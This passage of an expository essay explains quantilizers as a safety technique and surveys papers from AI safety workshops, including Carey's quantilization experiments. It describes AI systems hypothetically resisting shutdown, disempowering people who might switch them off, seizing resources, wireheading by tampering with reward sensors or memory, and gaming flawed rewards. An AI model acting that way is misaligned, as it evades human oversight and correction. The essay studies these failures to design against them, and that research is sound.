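| q | Crash | Clever trade | Ordinary trade | Index fund | Expected utility | Expected damage | Utility minus damage |
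|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.8099 | 5.74 | 0.05 | 5.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0 | 9.69 | 0.5 | 9.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 12.88 | 5 | 7.88 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 500 | −400 |

With q = 1, the agent imitates the human trader. With q = 0.1, it stops buying index funds and does much better than the human, at a small risk of a crash. With q = 0.0001, it acts like a maximizer, because the action that causes the crash takes up the entire top 0.0001 of the base distribution when actions are ranked by expected utility. Unlike a maximizer, though, a quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability in the base distribution, whatever the value of q.

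### The cost bound

Let c(a) be the cost of action a, meaning any harm that the utility function leaves out. The designer doesn't know c, but assumes that it is never negative. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. The definition guarantees that Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, since an action inside the stretch has exactly that probability and every other action has less. Costs aren't negative, so multiplying both sides by c(a) keeps the inequality, and summing over all actions gives

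Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of following the base distribution. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that.

Suppose one of 1,000 equally likely actions does 1,000 units of harm and the rest do none. Choosing from the base distribution gives an expected harm of 1. If the harmful action ranks in the top tenth by utility, a 0.1-quantilizer picks it with probability 1/100, so its expected harm is 10, the most the bound allows. A maximizer that ranks the harmful action first always takes it and does 1,000 units of harm. If the harmful action ranks below the top tenth, the quantilizer never takes it and does better than the base distribution. The designer doesn't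 need to know which action is harmful.

The bound is only relative to the base distribution, though. If the cost of 1,000 stands for a catastrophe, then both a 1% chance of it and the base distribution's 0.1% chance are intolerable. Quantilizing is safe only if the base distribution is much safer than the agent needs to be.

The same inequality covers any behaviour that worries the designer. If that behaviour has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of the behaviour. If people in the agent's position would almost never seize control of resources, or reduce deaths from cancer by giving patients another fatal disease, then a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times as likely as they are to do so. Both examples come from MIRI's announcement.

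MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. A well-known objection to satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximizer and hand control to it, since that is usually good enough. Taylor's quantilizer is at least partly protected from this. If a person would build such a maximizer once in a million cases, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000, however high the plan's expected utility.

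This also helps somewhat with the off switch, although the quantilizer doesn't solve the shutdown problem. If people rarely sabotage off switches, a quantilizer based on human behavior rarely will either, but a 0.001-quantilizer might still do so a thousand times as often as a person would. A quantilizer also has no reason to shut down on command.

### Why no other rule does better

The cost bound alone is a weak argument for quantilizing, because plain imitation has a lower expected cost. But Taylor also showed that, among all rules that guarantee the same bound, the quantilizer gets the most expected utility.

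Suppose the designer knows only that costs are never negative and that the base distribution's expected cost is at most k. For any rule for choosing actions, let S(a) be the probability that it picks action a, and let t be the largest value of the ratio S(a)/γ(a). By the reasoning above, the rule's expected cost is at most t × k. The designer can't guarantee a lower bound than this, because the action with the largest ratio might be the only one with any cost. If that action costs k/γ(a), the expected cost is k under the base distribution and t × k under the rule. So a designer who wants to guarantee an expected cost of at most k/q must ensure that the rule makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

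A quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any rule that respects this cap. It gives the best action as much probability as the cap permits, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other rule leaves some action below its cap while giving probability to a worse one, so moving probability from the worse action to the better one would raise its expected utility.

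A maximizer puts all its probability on one action, so in the example with 1,000 actions its ratio is 1,000. If there are infinitely many actions, as when an agent can choose any number between 0 and 1, the ratio can be infinite, and then there is no guarantee. Having the agent maximize utility minus a penalty for unusual actions doesn't solve this, because the agent still settles on a single action, and that action might be the one with the hidden harm.

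The rule keeps the very top of the ranking, where one would expect the strangest actions, because it assumes that the designer knows nothing about where the costs are. Suppose such a designer removes the top 1% of the base distribution from a 0.1-quantilizer. The agent now spreads its choices over the remaining 9%, so these actions become about 11.1 times as likely as in the base distribution, instead of 10 times. This weakens the guarantee and lowers expected utility. A designer with good reason to think that costs rise steeply near the top should cut it off, but the theorem does not take such information into account.

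In January 2016, Taylor connected the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target. The utility function is an estimate of what the designer wants. It is fairly accurate on average for actions drawn from the base distribution, but it may be badly wrong about a particular rare action. On this view, hidden cost is the amount by which the estimate is too high, and a quantilizer does as well as possible if the errors are in the worst possible places.

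The guarantee depends on the assumption that costs are never negative. If one of the 1,000 actions in the example instead cost 1,000,000 and another had a hidden benefit of 999,000 (a cost of −999,000), the base distribution's expected cost would still be 1. But if the costly action were in the top tenth and the beneficial one weren't, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost would be 10,000. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. The assumption is a serious restriction because ordinary human actions can have large unforeseen effects in both directions.

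At the other extreme, if the designer knows that no action can do much hidden damage, maximizing may be better. Quantilization is for cases in between, where an action can't be much better than it looks but might be far worse.

### Choosing q and finding a base distribution

Taylor's theorem gives the best rule for a given q, but it doesn't determine q. In the stock market example, utility minus damage is 5.69 for imitation, rises to 9.19 at q = 0.1, and falls to −400 for the maximizer. A designer with a reliable figure for the damage could calculate the best q, but could also have put the damage into the utility function. In practice, the designer would have to guess an upper limit on k, the base distribution's expected damage, and choose the q that maximizes expected utility minus k/q. If the actions hardly differ in utility, the best choice is q = 1, because a smaller q would add risk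 for almost no gain. In some tasks, every action with high utility does serious damage, so a small q is unsuitable and the designer needs a different utility function.

A harder problem is finding a base distribution worth trusting. Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that nobody knows how to write one down explicitly, and that the agent needs one it could sample many times without ever hitting a bad output. This requirement gets stricter as q gets smaller. For a 0.01-quantilizer to cause a disaster less than once in a million decisions, the designer needs a base distribution that causes one less than once in a hundred million, which can't be established by watching people make a few thousand decisions.

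The usual suggestion is to learn the base distribution from people. But a very good model of a person might predict their actions with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Any remaining spread might come from flaws in the model instead of real variety in human behaviour. One reply in forum discussions was that people could have thought of many different plans, and that they often miss the others by accident, not because they judged them bad. A designer might therefore vary the starting point, such as the first idea that comes to mind, and let the model continue from there. This sounds plausible, but the base distribution would no longer be just a record of what people do, and somebody would have to check that the new starting points are safe too.

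MIRI also concedes in its announcement that quantilizers do badly when the ordinary actions in γ tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A person working in a missile silo or a high-security laboratory has some chance of doing enormous harm by accident, and multiplying that chance by 100 is a bad idea. MIRI mentions a variant, "targeted-impact" quantilization, in which the agent needs to have a low impact only within a restricted domain. The designer might then get more of the benefits of maximization without a proportional rise in harm, but has to specify the domain correctly.

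### Many decisions in a row

The bound on expected harm applies to one decision. Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten decisions, and a disaster happens only if it takes one particular action at every step. Each action can be up to ten times as likely as it would be for a person, so the whole sequence can be up to 10¹⁰, or ten billion, times as likely. If a person had a one in a trillion chance of taking all ten actions, the quantilizer might have a one in a hundred chance.

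A designer can avoid this if each decision's cost is independent of the others and the costs add up. The expected cost of each decision is then at most ten times its base figure, and so is the expected total. Taylor worked out a case of this kind, a series of separate games in which both utilities and costs add. But the assumption excludes the sort of harm that worries people most, in which the agent does damage by combining steps that each look innocent.

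The alternative is to quantilize once, over complete plans. Every plan is then at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution, however many steps it has, and the original bound holds. But the agent gains very little. Suppose there are 100 independent decisions and a person's utility from each follows a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. The total has mean 500 and standard deviation 20. The average plan in the top tenth scores about 535, or 5.35 per decision, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over many decisions. A separate 0.1-quantilizer for each decision would average about 8.5. So the designer must choose between a strong guarantee with hardly any improvement over a person and a large improvement with a guarantee that depends on costs adding up.

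A more general version of the method covers problems in which each action changes the situation for the next one. Each situation carries an unknown penalty, and the agent limits how much more time it spends in any situation than the base policy would. A computer can find the best such policy in a reasonable time if the problem is finite and fully described. This version helps when the harm comes from being in a bad situation, but it still assumes that the penalties add up over time.

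*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies a similar idea to agents that receive false reward signals in some states. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward may settle in a state where the signal is wrong and the true reward is zero. A quantilizing agent instead picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. If 5 of 100 such states are corrupt and the threshold is 0.8, its average true reward is at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The guarantee is much weaker if the agent must spend most of its time travelling between good states, but it still rules out complete failure, which the paper could not do for an ordinary reward maximizer.

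### Computing the ranking

An exact quantilizer is as infeasible as an exact maximizer, since both need the expected utility of every action. But an approximate one is easy to build if q isn't too small. The agent draws n actions from the base distribution, estimates the utility of each, and takes the one with the highest estimate. It can only take an action it has drawn, so each action is at most n times as likely as under the base distribution, and the cost bound holds with n in place of 1/q. Bad utility estimates make the agent less useful, but the bound still holds because the proof doesn't assume the ranking is right.

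The method fails when good actions are very rare. If only one action in a billion solves the problem, the agent would need around a billion draws, and a designer would want it to search directly for a solution. Contributors to the forum discussions knew of no efficient general way to do this while keeping each action's probability close to what the base distribution permits. One proposal was to train a second system to bet, at fixed odds, on whether an action came from the agent or from the base distribution. It would win money whenever the agent favoured an action too heavily. Training the agent against this system would still require a good model of the base distribution. LessWrong describes the quantilizer as "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design, which seems fair for small values of q and a little harsh for large ones.

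### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

In November 2021, a writer on LessWrong argued that quantilizers add nothing new because they are practically equivalent to perfect optimizers that can only output short strategies. A quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ achieves about as much as an optimizer whose strategy must fit into n bits (zeros and ones), give or take a constant number of bits. By this measure, a 0.001-quantilizer corresponds to an optimizer with about ten bits of output plus the constant.

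The argument works in both directions. Suppose the base distribution favours short strategies, as it would if someone generated computer programs by tossing coins. The best n-bit strategy then has a base probability of about 1/2ⁿ, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q has to choose that strategy or one that scores at least as well. Conversely, suppose a fixed pseudo-random generator lists strategies from the base distribution. A list with a few times 2ⁿ entries is almost certain to include one from the top 1/2ⁿ. An optimizer can identify this strategy by its position on the list, which takes a few more than n bits, so it can do at least as well as a typical choice by the quantilizer.

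The writer added that MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and had generally been dissatisfied with this, so they shouldn't be satisfied with quantilizers either. A short message can do a lot of damage, for example by telling somebody to run a dangerous program.

This is a good objection to a quantilizer that draws on random programs, which nobody has reason to trust, but it is much weaker against one that draws on human behaviour. "Build a maximizer and give it control" may be a short strategy, and an optimizer with enough bits to express that strategy would choose it if it scored best. A person might do it less than once in a billion cases, and then a 0.001-quantilizer would do it less than once in a million. The constant in the argument hides this difference because it has to be large enough to cover every short strategy that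 people almost never choose. The equivalence also concerns only how well the two agents score on their goal. Taylor's bound concerns costs that the goal leaves out, which can differ enormously between two agents with the same score.

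## How much conceptual work did the SafeAI and AISafety workshops accept?

In 2019, AI safety got its own workshops at two large conferences. SafeAI first met in January at AAAI in Honolulu, and AISafety followed in August at IJCAI in Macao. The organizers invited work on corrigibility and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can, but little of it appeared in the proceedings. Of the 186 papers in nine volumes from the two series, about eight are clearly about idealized agents, and none of them is later than February 2021.

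### Who ran the workshops, and what they invited

The first SafeAI volume, CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019), had five editors: Huáscar Espinoza of CEA LIST (a French research institute), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the arms and aerospace company Lockheed Martin. All but Castillo-Effen also edited the first AISafety volume, CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019), with four others, including Freddy Lécué of the defence company Thales and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute.

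SafeAI's 2019 call for papers listed eighteen topics, from runtime monitoring and safety certification to corrigibility, reward hacking and the safety of AGI. Authors could send a full technical paper of six to eight pages, a short position paper of two to four, or a one-page proposal for a talk. AISafety asked for "theoretical, experimental and position papers" with similar limits. The short format suited conceptual papers, since four pages are enough for a definition and an argument. By 2023, though, SafeAI asked for position papers of five to seven pages, including references.

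Two or three members of the programme committee reviewed each paper, and they could see the authors' names unless the paper was submitted anonymously. Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, list a committee that included Stuart Russell, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, and people from NVIDIA, Intel and Renault. With such a mixed committee, a paper about utility functions might or might not get an expert reviewer.

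SafeAI was fairly selective about full papers. In 2021 it received 44 submissions and accepted 13 as full papers, or 29.5%, which is close to the 27% that AAAI's main conference accepted in 2015. The competition was probably weaker than at AAAI, since SafeAI welcomed papers that AAAI had rejected. AISafety likewise welcomed papers rejected by IJCAI. Posters were easier to get accepted, and with posters and one talk included, SafeAI's acceptance rate in 2021 was 56.8%.

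Both series published their proceedings on CEUR-WS. SafeAI's organizers told authors that CEUR-WS was archival only in the sense that published papers couldn't be removed, and compared it to a preprint server. IJCAI is stricter and treats an ISSN as a sign of formal publication. But SafeAI also let authors keep an accepted paper out of the proceedings, so they could safely submit the same text to a main track.

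### The count

The table counts a paper as being about idealized agents if its title indicates a general model of how an agent chooses, what it pursues or what incentives it has, without tying the model to an application, a data set or a type of neural network. It includes papers that accompany invited talks. It omits the AISafety workshops held in Vienna in 2022 (CEUR-WS, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (AISafety 2022)*, 2022) and in Macao in 2023, jointly with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning (CEUR-WS, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023*, 2023).

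| Workshop | Papers | About idealized agents | Their subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2019 | 22 | 1 | Utility functions and moral uncertainty |
| AISafety 2019 | 21 | 4 | Side effects, conservative agency, causal influence diagrams, wireheading |
| SafeAI 2020 | 24 | 1 | Truth-telling in debates between AI systems |
| AISafety 2020 | 16 | 1 | Extracting money from causal decision theorists |
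| SafeAI 2021 | 23 | 1 | Agents of bounded rationality that can modify themselves |
| AISafety 2021 | 18 | 0 | |
| SafeAI 2022 | 26 | 0 | |
| SafeAI 2023 | 28 | 0 | |
| AISafety 2024 | 8 | 0 | |

Titles are a rough guide, and a more generous reader might add about twenty papers. For example, dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019) lists a paper by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison on interrupting autonomous systems safely, which could be mainly about a model of an agent or a training method. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2021* (2021) includes Roman Yampolskiy's "Uncontrollability of Artificial Intelligence", which is surely conceptual but may not contain a model of a decision maker. Adding all twenty or so would bring the share to about 15%, still below the 20% at the two AAAI ethics workshops, where five of 25 papers had titles that met roughly the same test.

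The Honolulu workshop shows how little conceptual work there was. Its session "New Paradigms in AI and AGI Safety" had only two papers: one by Lê Nguyên Hoang on making alignment robust from end to end, and one by Gopal Sarma, Adam Safron and Nick Hay on biological simulation and neuropsychology. The only paper that clearly meets the test accompanied Peter Eckersley's invited talk, so it may not have gone through the ordinary selection.

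The best paper award went to a team from IBM Research for a paper on detecting backdoor attacks, according to *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), a report by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which co-organized the event. In a backdoor attack, somebody tampers with a neural network's training data so that the network misbehaves whenever its input contains a hidden trigger. The team's method detects such attacks by grouping the network's internal activations into clusters.

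AISafety's first edition accepted more conceptual work. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019) lists a session on the safety of reinforcement learning, and three of its four papers are in the table. Some of this work later appeared in main conference tracks. The table has one such paper from each volume of the following year and a half. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey's study of debate is in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2020* (2020), and Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's paper on causal decision theorists, who choose by what their actions would cause, is in dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2020* (2020). The last paper, by Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak, is in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2021* (2021). Judging by its title, it drops the usual assumption of perfect rationality.

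Neither dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* (2022) nor dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2023* (2023) lists a paper that clearly passes the test, although the 2022 volume has one by Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin on AI systems that manipulate people's preferences. It's hard to tell whether reviewers rejected papers that would pass or authors no longer sent them, because the organizers published only total numbers of submissions. The AISafety organizers were still inviting conceptual work in 2024. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*, list "paradigm shift articles about AI Safety" among the workshop's interests. They received only eleven submissions and accepted eight, on subjects such as autonomous vehicles and the detection of AI-generated text.

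SafeAI's latest volume appears to be from 2023 and AISafety's from 2024, and it is unclear whether either series met in 2025 or 2026. SafeAI's submission page still shows the 2023 call. Other workshops now cover some of the same topics. AAAI's 2025 workshops included one on data sets and evaluators for AI safety and another on preparing for a world with superintelligence. The first edition of Safe Physical AI, a workshop on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, was announced for IJCAI 2026.

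### Eckersley's case against utility functions

Eckersley worked at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organization. The subtitle of his paper is "or why your AGI should not have a utility function". As Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents it, the argument has four premises:

1. Some AI systems will make decisions that affect who lives and how well.
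2. No complete ranking of outcomes fits all of people's strong moral intuitions about such decisions.
3. People don't agree on which intuition to give up, so it would be irresponsible for a designer to build in an answer.
4. Learning from people, or weighing several goals against each other, doesn't remove the conflict as long as the result is a complete ranking.

A utility function ranks every outcome, so Eckersley concludes that high-stakes systems shouldn't have one.

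Eckersley supports premise 1 with the example of software that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests, and so implicitly trades one patient's lifespan against another's quality of life or fertility. One objection is that present systems make only small changes to the world. He answers that small decisions already raise the same tensions, and that a chain of such decisions can have large effects. The tensions probably exist, but the theorems he relies on compare populations of very different sizes, and a hospital's scheduling software will rarely face a choice like that. The premise is more convincing for an open-ended AGI than for most of his examples of current systems.

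Premise 2 comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Eckersley uses two theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. In a rough version of the simpler one, with invented numbers, 1,000 people each have a welfare of 100, where anything above 0 is a life worth living.

- Raise them all to 101, and add a million people with a welfare of 1. Everyone who was there before is better off and the new lives are worth living, so this doesn't seem worse.
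- Give everyone a welfare of 2 instead. Arrhenius assumes that if the badly-off group is large enough, an equal population like this is at least as good as the unequal one. Suppose that a million is enough.
- Raise everyone to 3. Everyone gains, so this is better.

By these steps, a population of 1,001,000 people with lives barely worth living is better than the original population of 1,000 very happy people. But many people also believe that some very happy population is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members' lives are barely worth living. If the original 1,000 are such a population, the judgements form a cycle, and no complete ranking can satisfy all four.

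The obvious response is to give up one of the four. Michael Huemer, whom Eckersley cites, has defended the "repugnant conclusion" that a large enough population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley replies in premise 3 that there is too much uncertainty and too little political agreement for anyone to build this view into a machine. But the machine still needs a way to handle such choices. He suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal, or do research to break the tie, and he admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing can also violate an intuition, and the people it asks have no consistent ranking either.

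The reasoning for premise 4 is mostly sound. A system that learns its objective from human choices picks up the contradictions in those choices and must resolve them to produce a complete ranking. Adding up several goals also produces a ranking, so the theorem applies to the sum.

### What uncertainty buys

Eckersley proposes that the machine should be explicitly uncertain, and he works out how uncertain it must be. In one version, it may leave two outcomes unranked. If it accepts the first three judgements in the example, they imply that the final population ranks above the original one, so the two can't be incomparable. It must therefore leave at least two of the four comparisons open.

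In the other version, the machine assigns a probability to each outcome being better than another. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four judgements. The probabilities of breaking them must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one must be 25% or more. For a circle of n + 1 judgements, at least one probability must be 1/(n + 1) or more. Eckersley derives this bound by a longer route, and it is correct.

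The best reply to Eckersley's conclusion is that an agent can be uncertain about its objective and still have a utility function. If it gives a 70% chance to utility function U₁ and a 30% chance to U₂, it can maximize 0.7 × U₁ + 0.3 × U₂, which is itself a utility function and ranks every outcome. Eckersley objects that such sums need an exchange rate between theories that measure different things. If a designer adds total wellbeing to average wellbeing, with weights that look sensible for the present population, the average may hardly matter once the population is much larger. This makes the weights hard to justify, but an agent could still use them.

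The proposal therefore depends mostly on its decision rule. Eckersley suggests drawing an action at random from those that are sufficiently likely to be best, and notes that others have called such a rule "quantilized", citing Taylor's 2016 workshop paper. The two rules are only partly similar, because Taylor's bound on hidden costs depends on a base distribution that the designer trusts, and Eckersley's rule doesn't specify one. He claims only that when the machine violates an intuition, it won't keep sacrificing the same objective, which is a weaker claim than Taylor's.

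He ends with two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disable or disempower other agents. The second is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless those other agents are likely to threaten a wide range of objectives. People who might switch an agent off threaten nearly any goal it could have, so they fall under this exception, and the second conjecture is very little reassurance about the shutdown problem.

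Eckersley thanks Amanda Askell for presenting an early version of the paper as a poster at NIPS (now NeurIPS) in 2017. It is unclear whether he published the argument again after the Honolulu workshop.

### Wireheading in partially embedded agents

"Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents", by Arushi Majha, Sayan Sarkar and Davide Zagami, was a poster paper at AISafety 2019. An agent wireheads if it gets its reward by tampering with whatever produces or records the reward instead of doing its task. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an implanted wire.

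An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. A real robot, for example, runs on hardware that its own actions could in principle affect. AIXI is not embedded, because it receives observations and rewards from outside and sends actions back, but nothing it does can change its own workings. A partially embedded agent can affect some of its own parts but not others.

How the agent can cheat depends on which parts are exposed. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward whenever its camera shows a clean floor. If it can reach only the camera, it might cover the lens with a picture of a clean floor. If it can write to the memory that stores its reward, it doesn't need the picture. Locking the memory might prevent the second trick but not the first, so classifying the possibilities is useful even without a solution. Hibbard's 2015 paper at AAAI's ethics workshop had dealt with a closely related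 problem, agents that corrupt their reward generator.

It is also unclear whether Majha, Sarkar and Zagami submitted the paper to another venue. None of them has a paper in the later volumes in the table.

### On the same programme as the engineers

CSER wanted the workshops to "embed safety in the wider field" and to give good safety research somewhere to appear. In *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, their opening slides for SafeAI 2020, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) said that the field had to be "voraciously interdisciplinary" to be of any use. They also warned that any of the day's papers could probably be criticised harshly, since each had most likely missed some important issue, and asked the audience to keep its criticism constructive.

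The format gave people from different fields a chance to argue. Speakers at SafeAI 2021 had ten minutes each and then joined a panel with the others in their session. A discussant critically reviewed the session's papers. But the organizers grouped papers by topic, so the closest discussion was usually among people working on similar problems. In Macao, the papers on conservative agency and causal influence diagrams were in one session, and those on autonomous vehicles were in the next. Three of the eight papers on idealized agents were posters, and at SafeAI 2021 presenters had two minutes to pitch each poster.

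The organizers' reports for 2021, 2023 and 2024 list titles and speakers but don't describe the discussions, so there is little direct evidence of what engineers and theorists thought of each other's work. By 2023, the more general questions seem to have moved to the invited programme. SafeAI billed a panel with Stuart Russell and Song-Chun Zhu as the "opening and main event" that year. The panel discussed AGI and alignment, according to Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*. Conitzer also gave an invited talk on the foundations of cooperative AI. Of the workshop's 28 papers, two were about assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose, and many of the rest were about attacks on neural networks.

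Eckersley's next contribution was the more practical SafeLife, an environment for studying the side effects of agents' actions, which he and Carroll Wainwright presented at SafeAI 2020. John Burden and two of the workshop's founders, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, reported experiments in SafeLife at SafeAI 2021. Judging by the titles, nobody in the later volumes took up Eckersley's impossibility argument.

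## What did the workshops at ICLR and NeurIPS accept, and under what rules?

SafeML, a workshop on safe machine learning, met at ICLR in New Orleans on 6 May 2019, between the first SafeAI workshop and the first AISafety workshop. Most of its papers were about neural networks, but Ryan Carey of Oxford tested how well Taylor's quantilizer works when it learns from human demonstrations. The workshop had no formal proceedings, and its rules made it easy to submit the same work elsewhere.

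### A trial run

The organizers of *Safe Machine Learning* (SafeML), a workshop at ICLR 2019, called for extended abstracts of up to four pages. Authors could submit more, but reviewers didn't have to read past the fourth page. The organizers seem to have raised the limit to eight pages when they extended the deadline. Authors could submit papers that were under review at another conference or workshop. The organizers posted accepted papers on the SafeML website, and authors presented them as posters or talks.

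An author could therefore show a new definition to reviewers and an audience, find out what confused them, and still submit the paper to a main track. Other workshops had similar rules. *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning*, a workshop at ICML 2019, even accepted papers that a conference or journal had recently published. Some organizers were stricter. The *call for papers* for one NeurIPS 2022 workshop excluded papers under review elsewhere, except at that year's main conference, and required authors to withdraw a paper from the workshop if the main conference accepted it. TSRML (2022), a workshop on trustworthy machine learning, recommended six pages but allowed an appendix of any length.

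Short reading limits are a particular problem for theory. Someone who stopped after four pages of Carey's paper would have seen all his theorems but none of the proofs or experimental results. The proofs in "Corrigibility" would fit in a workshop paper, but many proofs about learning agents wouldn't. Acceptance under such rules is therefore weak evidence that a theorem is correct.

The workshops did accept some theory under these rules. Krakovna (2019) reports in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that five of the 35 papers she and her co-organizers accepted were on long-term safety. Fourteen were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a neural network. She attributes this to the submissions, since half of the ones on near-term safety were about adversarial examples.

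Judging by Krakovna's summaries, two of the five long-term papers, or about 6% of the workshop, deal with general models of agents: Carey's paper and Vanessa Kosoy's "Delegative Reinforcement Learning". A reinforcement learner finds out what earns reward by trying things. This works badly in a world with traps, situations that do lasting damage to the agent's prospects, because the agent may recognize a trap only after falling into it. Kosoy's agent hands some decisions to an outside advisor. According to Krakovna's summary, the agent avoids the traps, and its average shortfall per step compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero over time.

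### Quantilizing human demonstrations

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considered an agent that has an explicit reward function and a set of human demonstrations. The agent's true performance is the explicit reward plus a hidden reward that the designer didn't write down. Carey assumes that the demonstrators do reasonably well by the hidden part, so that it averages at least −k over their actions. He then asks which strategy guarantees the best performance, whatever the hidden reward turns out to be. The answer depends on what limits the designer can put on it:

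| Limit on the hidden reward | Best strategy | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizing | The quantilizer's average explicit reward, minus k/q, minus (1/q − 1) × c |
| Never below −c | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | The highest explicit reward minus c, or the demonstrators' average minus k |
| None | Imitating | The demonstrators' average minus k |

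Taylor had covered the case in which hidden effects are never positive, so that c = 0. Carey's extension allows some hidden benefits, which raises the possible loss. Suppose k = 1 and the agent is a 0.1-quantilizer. With c = 0, it can lose at most 10 to hidden effects, but with c = 2, it can lose 10 + 9 × 2 = 28. This happens if nine tenths of the demonstrations have a hidden benefit of 2 and the other tenth have a hidden loss of 28. The average hidden effect is still −1, but the harmful tenth may be the actions with the highest explicit reward.

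The theorem behind the second row is too strong as printed. It implies that no strategy can guarantee more than maximizing does, or more than imitating does. This is false if imitating guarantees 4 and maximizing guarantees 9, because maximizing then guarantees more than imitating. The proof supports only the weaker claim that no strategy can beat the larger of the two guarantees, which is enough for Carey's conclusion. The mistake is easy to fix, but reviewers can miss this kind of mistake when they don't have to read the appendix.

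For the experiments, Carey took three standard test environments and gave the agents a flawed reward in each:

| Environment | Explicit reward | True goal | Demonstrations | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
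| Video Pinball | The game's score | A high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Trapped the ball there |

Carey played Mountain Car himself, and he and a student volunteer produced the Hopper demonstrations in about four hours. Their separate totals add up to 3,735, so one of the figures is wrong. The pinball games came from an existing data set. To build a quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by explicit reward and trained a neural network to copy those in the top fraction q, whereas the imitator copied all the demonstrations. He tested values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01, with five training runs for each.

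In all three environments, the maximizer earned a high explicit reward but did badly at the true goal, and the quantilizers outperformed it. But only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper did substantially better than the imitator. Quantilizers with a larger q hardly improved on the imitator in Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

These results don't follow the theory closely. Of the three environments, only Video Pinball meets the condition for Taylor's guarantee, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score. But quantilizing worked best in Hopper, where people who leaned forward more also tended to move better, so the agent learned from better demonstrations. This suggests that, in practice, quantilizing will beat imitation when the explicit reward tracks the true goal across the things people actually do. It can then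 also beat maximizing if the explicit reward is misleading for behaviour that people rarely or never show.

Carey points out that his quantilizers only approximate the ones in the theorems, because they must learn to imitate human behaviour from a sample. The size of that sample may have mattered a great deal, since the top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, and four games are probably too few for a network to learn pinball well.

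Carey's abstract says that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is more favourable than his results. Krakovna repeated the stronger claim in her report, writing that the quantilizer beat both the imitator and the maximizer everywhere. SafeML's list, *Accepted Papers*, includes Carey's paper, but the paper's header identifies it as an ICLR conference paper. The header probably came with the ICLR template that the workshop asked authors to use. Somebody who found only the PDF could easily think the paper had been in the main track.

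### NeurIPS in 2017 and 2022

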